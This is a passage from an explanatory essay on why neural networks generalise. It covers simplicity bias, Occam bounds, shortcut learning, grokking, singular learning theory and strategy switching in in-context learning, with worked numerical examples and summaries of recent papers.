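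Mingard and colleagues tested this by increasing the spread of the random weights. This moves a network from an "ordered" regime into a "chaotic" one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. A chaotic network was still more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, but not by enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

They then used each prior to predict what training would find. A function that disagrees with the target on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of matching it on 64 random examples, while one that disagrees on 1% has about a 53% chance. From error rates like these, they estimated the likelihood at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior. The resulting posterior closely matched the functions that gradient descent found. In these experiments, training behaved much like drawing random sets of weights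 until one fitted the data.

This is good evidence about small networks on small problems, where researchers can write out the entire function. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that comparing it with Solomonoff's universal prior adds anything. The networks' prior resembles that of a particular compression algorithm, and someone must still explain why this prior suits real data.

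### Compressed networks and guarantees

Wilson argues that a model class can fit noise and still predict well if it has enough flexibility, a loss that requires a close fit, and a soft preference for simple solutions. He and Pavel Izmailov had earlier reproduced Zhang's random-label results with Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities directly to functions. Gaussian processes can fit almost anything but strongly favour smooth curves.

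Wilson supports the argument with bounds like the Occam bound. Storing a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits. With 50,000 training examples, the Occam margin is then about 15, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. A margin of 0.2 would require describing the network in about 5,800 bits. This is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight, but it can be enough if most weights follow from a fixed rule and only a few adjustments need recording. Researchers published informative bounds of this general kind for image classifiers in 2019 and 2022.

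Unlike measures of capacity, these bounds distinguish real labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that fits them all must almost always have a description at least that long, so its margin is above 1. A network that fits the real labels can have a much shorter description. But fitting label noise also makes the description longer. If one in ten binary labels is wrong at random, a perfect fit needs almost half a bit per example, and the margin cannot fall much below 0.4.

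Wilson says that the bounds are consistent with large language models too. These models train on so much text that their weights need less compression. Under the 2022 Chinchilla recipe, a model sees about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each weight. If each weight took 4 bits and each token counted as an independent example, the Occam margin for predicting the next token would be about 0.26. With 200 tokens per weight, it would be 0.08. These figures only illustrate the scale, because neighbouring tokens are far from independent and language models are usually measured by log loss, which has no upper limit.

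### Predicting which feature a network will use

If networks favour short descriptions, description length should predict which of several patterns they learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) tested this with images of handwritten digits. The networks had to classify each digit as below 5 or not, and each image could contain three kinds of clue: the digit's shape, its colour, and a "watermark" of 32 black or white pixels along one edge.

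They score a predictor by a two-part code:

total bits = bits to describe the predictor + N × average log loss per label,

where N is the number of training examples. On a graph of total bits against N, each predictor is a straight line that starts at its description length and rises by its average loss. A simple but inaccurate predictor starts low and rises steeply. The theory says that a network will use whichever predictor has the lowest line, and will therefore switch when two lines cross:

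N at the switch = extra bits to describe the better predictor / bits it saves per label.

In the first scenario, shape always matches the label and colour matches it 75% of the time. Encoding each label therefore takes 0.81 more bits with a predictor based on colour than with one based on shape. If the shape predictor takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the learner should switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples. If colour matches the label 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch should come at about 2,130 examples.

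In the second scenario, the label disagrees with the digit's shape 15% of the time, so a network that relies on shape loses 0.61 bits per label. Red means a high digit in half of the images and a low one in the other half, so colour alone is useless. But the watermark shows which half an image belongs to, so colour and watermark together determine the label exactly. To use them, a network has to memorise 100 watermarks. If that takes 3,050 more bits than learning the shapes, the network should switch from shape to colour and watermark at about 5,000 examples.

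Marty and colleagues used prequential coding to estimate the real description lengths. They made a separate dataset for each clue by shuffling the other clues so that those carried no information, then trained new networks on larger and larger samples. The description length is the total loss above the final level, added up until the predictions stop improving. A predictor is therefore simple if the network learns it from few examples.

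They then trained small networks with two hidden layers on the full images. To see which clue a network was using, they shuffled one clue at a time among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In the first scenario, networks relied on colour when trained on small samples and on shape when trained on larger ones. In the second, they switched from shape to the watermark as the samples grew. Larger sets of watermarks delayed this switch, as the theory predicts.

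The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues consider only predictors that use separate clues, so their theory doesn't cover mixtures. They also kept the task and the networks small because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

The result is stronger as a prediction than as an explanation. Learning curves for each clue alone predicted what networks would do when all the clues were present. But the description lengths were measured with the same kind of network, so the experiment doesn't show that networks favour functions that are short in any language independent of the network. A different network might learn watermarks faster than shapes, and watermarks would then count as simpler by this measure.

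### When the simple function is the wrong one

More data helped in the first scenario but could hurt in the second, because a network that relies on watermarks fails on new ones. Marty and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity can prevent failures outside the training data when the reliable clue is the simpler one, and cause them when it is the more complex one. Some intermediate sample sizes may be large enough to rule out simple but unreliable clues and too small to make complex unreliable ones worth learning.

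A shortcut is an easy but unreliable clue. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water in photographs, so a classifier can do well by using the background, but it then misclassifies a duck on grass. This error doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

For hard problems, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends disfavoring simple solutions. Problems such as vision took evolution millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution that appears to work is probably a shortcut. The paper uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If such a network does well on a supposedly difficult dataset, the dataset probably contains one. Applying this advice requires knowing from other evidence that the problem is hard.

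Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained to match images with text. In one type of network, they replaced the usual sharp-cornered activation function with a smoother one. They measured the bias as the network's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image, divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. The table shows results for one network after further training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A setting of 1.0 gives the original function, and lower settings give smoother ones.

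| Setting | Measured bias | Accuracy on the original and two newer test sets | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.7% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.0% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.1% | 78.6% | 26.6% |

The corruptions include noise, blur and fog. The attack uses the network's gradients to find tiny pixel changes that make it misclassify an image. A stronger bias slightly improved accuracy on new images but made the network much easier to attack, possibly because a classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes to resist such changes.

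The best setting also depended on the images and the network. On wildlife photographs, which contain more fine detail, this network did best at 0.9. A vision transformer, another type of network, already had a stronger bias and did best on those photographs when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias. Most accuracy gains were a few percentage points or less, and smoothing the activation function may change other things besides simplicity. Their measure also concerns fine detail in images, which is only loosely related to description length.

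Damien Teney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They traced the bias largely to ReLU, the standard activation function, and found that it is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the simplicity account leaves out its most important step, showing that a preference for simplicity leads to good predictions. Its defenders identify an implicit preference among functions that fit the training data perfectly, such as a preference for small weights, call it a preference for simplicity, and then assume that it leads to good predictions. Classical learning theory proves that low-capacity classes have small gaps between training and true error, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an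 individual function. They say that the account relies on the name "simplicity" in place of such a theorem.

Their objection is stronger because simplicity depends on the language, even when simplicity means small weights. In the earlier linear model, the weights 1 and 2 predict an output of 1 for the inputs 1 and 0. Measuring the first input in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its values ten times as large. Gradient descent from zero again finds the smallest weights that fit, but the model now predicts 4.8 for the same case. Both models fit the training example perfectly with the smallest possible weights for their units, and the mathematics doesn't determine which units are right.

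The Occam bound gives each network its own margin, but it doesn't seem to supply the missing theorem. It doesn't explain why a trained network has a short description, which depends on the data, or why some networks with no known short description predict well. The earlier objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues, that a small margin depends on an assumption about the problem, seems only partly right. Once someone has compressed a trained network using a code fixed in advance, its short description is an observation, and the bound holds whatever the source of the data.

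Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption. One is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They object that this is a very strong claim about the world. The success of machine learning may be evidence for it, but using it to explain that success would then be circular. The claim is also too general to explain the evidence from image and table tasks, where the best strength of the bias varies. Simple laws can produce complicated data, so even if Chen is right about laws, it doesn't follow that a short function can label photographs.

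Another possible explanation is that people make the data simple. Researchers choose categories, standardise measurements and discard unclear cases, which may leave patterns that a network can find easily. This would explain why performance often drops outside carefully prepared datasets, since the same choices can create shortcuts. But the explanation works less well for language models, because much of their training text comes from the internet with little such preparation.

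The most modest approach is to study why the bias suits each domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that recur at different scales, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. This explanation is easier to test than a general claim about the world, since researchers can measure the regularities and check whether networks do worse without them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach something of a retreat, because it replaces a general principle with separate findings about each domain, and the bias that suits a domain may not be a preference for simplicity.

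## Competition between solutions during neural network training

The experiments on simplicity bias were mostly done on networks before or after training. During training, a network can move from one way of solving a task to another, which researchers often describe as competition between solutions. These solutions share the same weights, unlike bettors, who each have their own money.

### Grokking

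In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues reported an odd delay in networks learning arithmetic. A typical task is addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 entries in the addition table and has to predict the rest. It soon gets every training example right but does badly on the others, much as a lookup table would. If training continues on the same examples, accuracy on the others can jump to nearly 100% much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

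*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network. In a network trained to add, one circuit memorises the training examples and the other computes the sum. Once a circuit fits the examples, training can lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs, which makes the answers more confident. But larger outputs need larger weights, and weight decay penalises a larger weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A circuit is efficient if it produces confident outputs with a small norm.

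On this account, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually replaces the memorising circuit with the generalising one. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, each with an adjustable strength. Both tables were right on the training examples, but only one was right on new examples. Grokking appeared when that table was more efficient but slower to learn. When it was less efficient, the simulation never generalised, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, it generalised without a delay.

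A circuit that loses the competition doesn't always disappear. Suppose a memorising circuit needs twice the weight norm of a generalising circuit to produce the same output. If output is proportional to the weights, as in a single layer, the combination with the smallest overall norm gets 80% of its output from the generalising circuit and 20% from the memorising one. With two or more layers, output grows faster than in proportion to the weights, and the norm is smallest when the generalising circuit produces all of the output.

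On this account, a memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm as the dataset grows, because it has to store every example, while a generalising circuit needs no change. Below some critical dataset size, memorising should therefore require a smaller norm than generalising. Weight norm here is analogous to description length in a two-part code.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels to measure memorisation on its own. To measure generalisation, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric method such networks use for modular addition produced over 95% of the output. As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same outputs on larger datasets, and generalising networks did not. But results varied a lot between random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

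A more surprising prediction was that a network could "ungrok". Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, which also fits the theory, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

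Near the critical training set size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up using both, though the theory doesn't require this. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new examples, including one with 83%.

### The dispute over weight norm

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggested that gradient descent has some other effect that favours efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to that effect.

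Later work made this gap look more serious. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks grokked without weight decay and finished with larger norms than they started with. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar evidence and concludes that a falling norm is "neither necessary nor universally diagnostic" of grokking. These results show that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall. They are less decisive about efficiency, which compares the norms two circuits need to produce the same outputs. Untrained weights don't produce useful outputs, so a final norm above the starting one doesn't show that memorising would have needed a smaller norm.

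In networks trained with weight decay, the weight norm seems to matter for grokking, but researchers disagree about how. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that five networks of the same width all grokked at similar norms, and interprets this as a threshold. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm decreased during the delay between memorising and generalising in all 14 runs that had a real delay. The norm at memorisation didn't predict the length of the delay, but networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) likewise concludes that the norm controls how quickly networks go from memorising to generalising and is not a hard threshold. It suggests that the formation of circuits may determine what the network learns, and that the norm may determine when it generalises.

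*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests whether the norm is enough to explain the grokking delay. An extra training objective encouraged the network to represent the true structure of the task. In the best case this made grokking 2.75 times faster, even though it raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. The experimenters also forced 15 networks without the extra objective to follow the same changes in norm, and none generalised. In this case, the acceleration came from the structure the network had learned.

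Delayed generalisation (grokking) doesn't prove that circuits are competing. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites work that found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no such circuits.

### Free energy

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory compares solutions without identifying any circuits. It treats each solution as a region in the space of possible weights and estimates the posterior probability a Bayesian learner would give that region. This probability depends on the average loss L at the region's best point and on the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the region shrinks as we require a closer fit.

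Suppose a network has two weights, and moving either away from its best value increases the loss by the square of the distance. The settings within a tolerance ε of the lowest loss form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the second weight has no effect, these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. In general, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, with λ equal to 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip.

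With n data points, a setting whose average loss is within 1/n of the best loses less than one extra unit in total, so it keeps a good share of its weight. Much worse settings count for almost nothing. The weight of the region is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume within 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the natural logarithm gives the region's free energy:

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n.

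The region with the lower free energy has more posterior weight. When each of d weights affects the loss separately, λ is d/2 and the second term of the free energy is the parameter penalty used in MDL. Neural networks have many redundant weights, so their λ is less than d/2.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 nats and λ = 20.

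| Data points | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144.5 | 238.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,146.1 | 1,184.2 |
| 14,400 | 1,631.9 | 1,631.5 |
| 100,000 | 11,057.6 | 10,230.3 |

The complex solution fits better throughout, but a Bayesian learner prefers the simple one until n reaches about 14,400. The switch is fairly sudden, with the odds going from 90 to 1 in favour of the simple solution about 500 data points before the crossing to 90 to 1 against it 500 points after. The formula leaves out smaller terms that can move the crossing, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) cautions that predicted crossings at small sample sizes are especially sensitive to them.

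This trade-off doesn't explain grokking by itself. Both the memorising and the generalising solution have almost no training loss, so the formula favours the one with the smaller λ at every sample size. It doesn't explain why the network memorises first. The dataset also stays the same during grokking, so n doesn't change.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore treat which solution a Bayesian would prefer and when training reaches it as separate questions. They estimated λ in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, λ peaked before the network generalised and then fell as its accuracy on new examples improved, even though the estimates used only the training data.

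Cullen and colleagues' formulas for λ are weaker evidence that λ falls than the measured curve is. With the network's 1,024 hidden units, the memorising solution has a λ of at most 27,136, while the general formula gives 80,896 for the generalising solution, which should have the lower value. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was calculated by treating half of the network as frozen. They also note that λ would be lower if the generalising solution effectively used fewer units.

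### λ and compression

A region's volume also matters in MDL, where a large region takes fewer bits to describe because the sender doesn't have to specify the weights as precisely. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used this to build a two-part code for models with redundant weights. If the model class contains the true source, the code needs about λ log n more bits than a code designed for that source.

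They then tested whether λ predicts how far real networks can be compressed, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights at many stages of training. They rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relation was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98).

In these models, λ rose during training, whereas in the grokking experiment it eventually fell. The free-energy formula may explain the difference, because language models mostly see new text as they train, and a larger sample can justify a more complex solution. But the straight-line fit leaves out some stages of training. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that estimates of λ depend on the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

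### Memorising and generalising from a prompt

Some networks go from generalising to memorising, the reverse of grokking. The clearest cases involve in-context learning in transformers, the kind of network that language models use. A transformer learns in context when it works out a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on prompts with 16 input-output pairs. In each prompt, a hidden rule, called the task, related outputs to inputs, and the training tasks came from a fixed set. A network could memorise this set and infer which task a prompt used, or it could use ridge regression, a standard method that also works on new tasks.

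The fully trained networks memorised the training tasks when there were 128 or fewer, and used something close to ridge regression when there were 362 or more. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first moved towards ridge regression during training and then away from it. Carroll and colleagues explain this reversal with the free-energy trade-off, treating training time as if it were sample size. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but its λ grows with the number of tasks. They estimated that it overtakes the λ of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the reversal first appears.

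The theory only partly matches the experiment. Above 32 tasks, the estimated λ for memorising stopped rising. The theory also predicts that every network will eventually stop using ridge regression, but networks trained on many tasks never did during the experiment. Carroll and colleagues stress that gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and that nobody yet knows what principle makes it behave similarly.

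Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. Their three settings were linear regression, classification and a task in which each prompt lists balls drawn from one of D urns and the network predicts the next ball. In the urn task, the memorising strategy is a Bayesian mixture over the D urns from training. The generalising strategy adds 1 to the count of each type of ball and predicts each type in proportion to its new count. If there are eight types and three of the first five balls are red, it gives red a probability of 4/13.

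They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. After N steps of training, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising).

Each strategy's complexity was estimated by compressing the program and data it needs. The memorising strategy needs a list of all the urns, so it gets more complex as the number of urns, D, grows. Three parameters were fitted: α and γ set how fast evidence accumulates, and β, an exponent in the second term, sets how heavily complexity counts.

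Across 72 comparisons covering different network sizes and tasks, this formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time. In the experiments, the switches followed this pattern, though the last ones came later than predicted. Wider networks memorised more and had a lower fitted β.

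This is the closest match between network training and the running example, where simplicity sets the starting odds and predictive success then shifts them. However, evidence accumulates more slowly than under Bayes's rule, since Bayes's rule would make the first term proportional to N. The fit also relies on settings where two strategies account for nearly all the behaviour. Because the formula describes only outputs, it cannot show whether the network contains two separate predictors.

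### Strategies that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network that switched strategies. They trained a two-layer transformer on prompts showing two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third character to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

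The network could find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label, or it could remember which label belonged to the third character and look for that label in the prompt. Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test prompts to tell these strategies apart. Early in training, the network mostly followed the swapped labels, which meant it was using the first strategy. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and after that the network mostly used the second.

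The second layer hardly changed during this switch. In both strategies, it finds the right label and copies it to the output. The first layer's output did change, because it attaches information about each character to the label that follows in the copying strategy but processes each label separately in the memory strategy. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, all but the very earliest behaved almost as before.

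The copying and memory strategies competed for the first layer but shared the second, and the sharing helped copying, the temporary strategy, appear. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data whose labels changed from prompt to prompt, so only copying could solve it, and the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up using memory. A second layer from a network that had never learned copying also worked, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Once the memory strategy had fully formed, copying no longer emerged. They call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition", a term from game theory.

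They also got the network to keep using the copying strategy by making the two matching drawings identical. In the original data, the matching characters were different drawings of the same class, which made them harder to match. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues suggests a similar result, since a memorising strategy with no loss advantage would never take over.

### Where the market picture fails

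"Competition" reasonably describes these changes in that one solution gains influence over the output as another loses it. But the mechanism differs from a betting market in several ways.

If two hypotheses both predict every result in a dataset perfectly, Bayesian updating on those results never changes the odds between them, however often it is repeated. The prior affects those odds only once, before updating begins. A network that groks, however, moves from one solution that fits its training data perfectly to another. Varma and colleagues attribute this move to weight decay, which, at every training step, penalises the solution that needs larger weights to produce the same outputs.

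The ratio between two bettors' wealth depends only on their own predictions, but how fast a circuit grows in a neural network depends on both its accuracy and how much error the other circuits have already removed. Gradient descent adjusts every weight according to the error that remains in the network's combined output. Once a memorising circuit fits the examples, little error is left to drive the growth of a generalising one.

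This is closer to the biological case in which a colour's advantage depends on how common the other colours are. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, each circuit's strength is the product of two adjustable numbers. When these are about equal, the strength grows at a rate proportional to its current size, as a type of organism does under the replicator equation. But the remaining error signal plays the role of fitness, and the other circuit can reduce it.

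Gradient descent has no budgets either. Varma and colleagues say that training "reallocates" norm from one circuit to the other, but nothing keeps the total constant. The total fell in their simulation and rose in some networks trained without weight decay. The strength of weight decay is a bit like a price for norm, except that it is set by the experimenter rather than by trading.

The most important difference from a market is that solutions in a neural network share weights. Removing one bettor from a market leaves the others' money untouched, but removing the second layer of the network that Singh and colleagues studied would disable both strategies. In the Hayek machine, an agent whose work helped two others would need payment from at least one of them to survive. The shared layer needs no payment because gradient descent adjusts its weights directly according to their effect on the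 loss.
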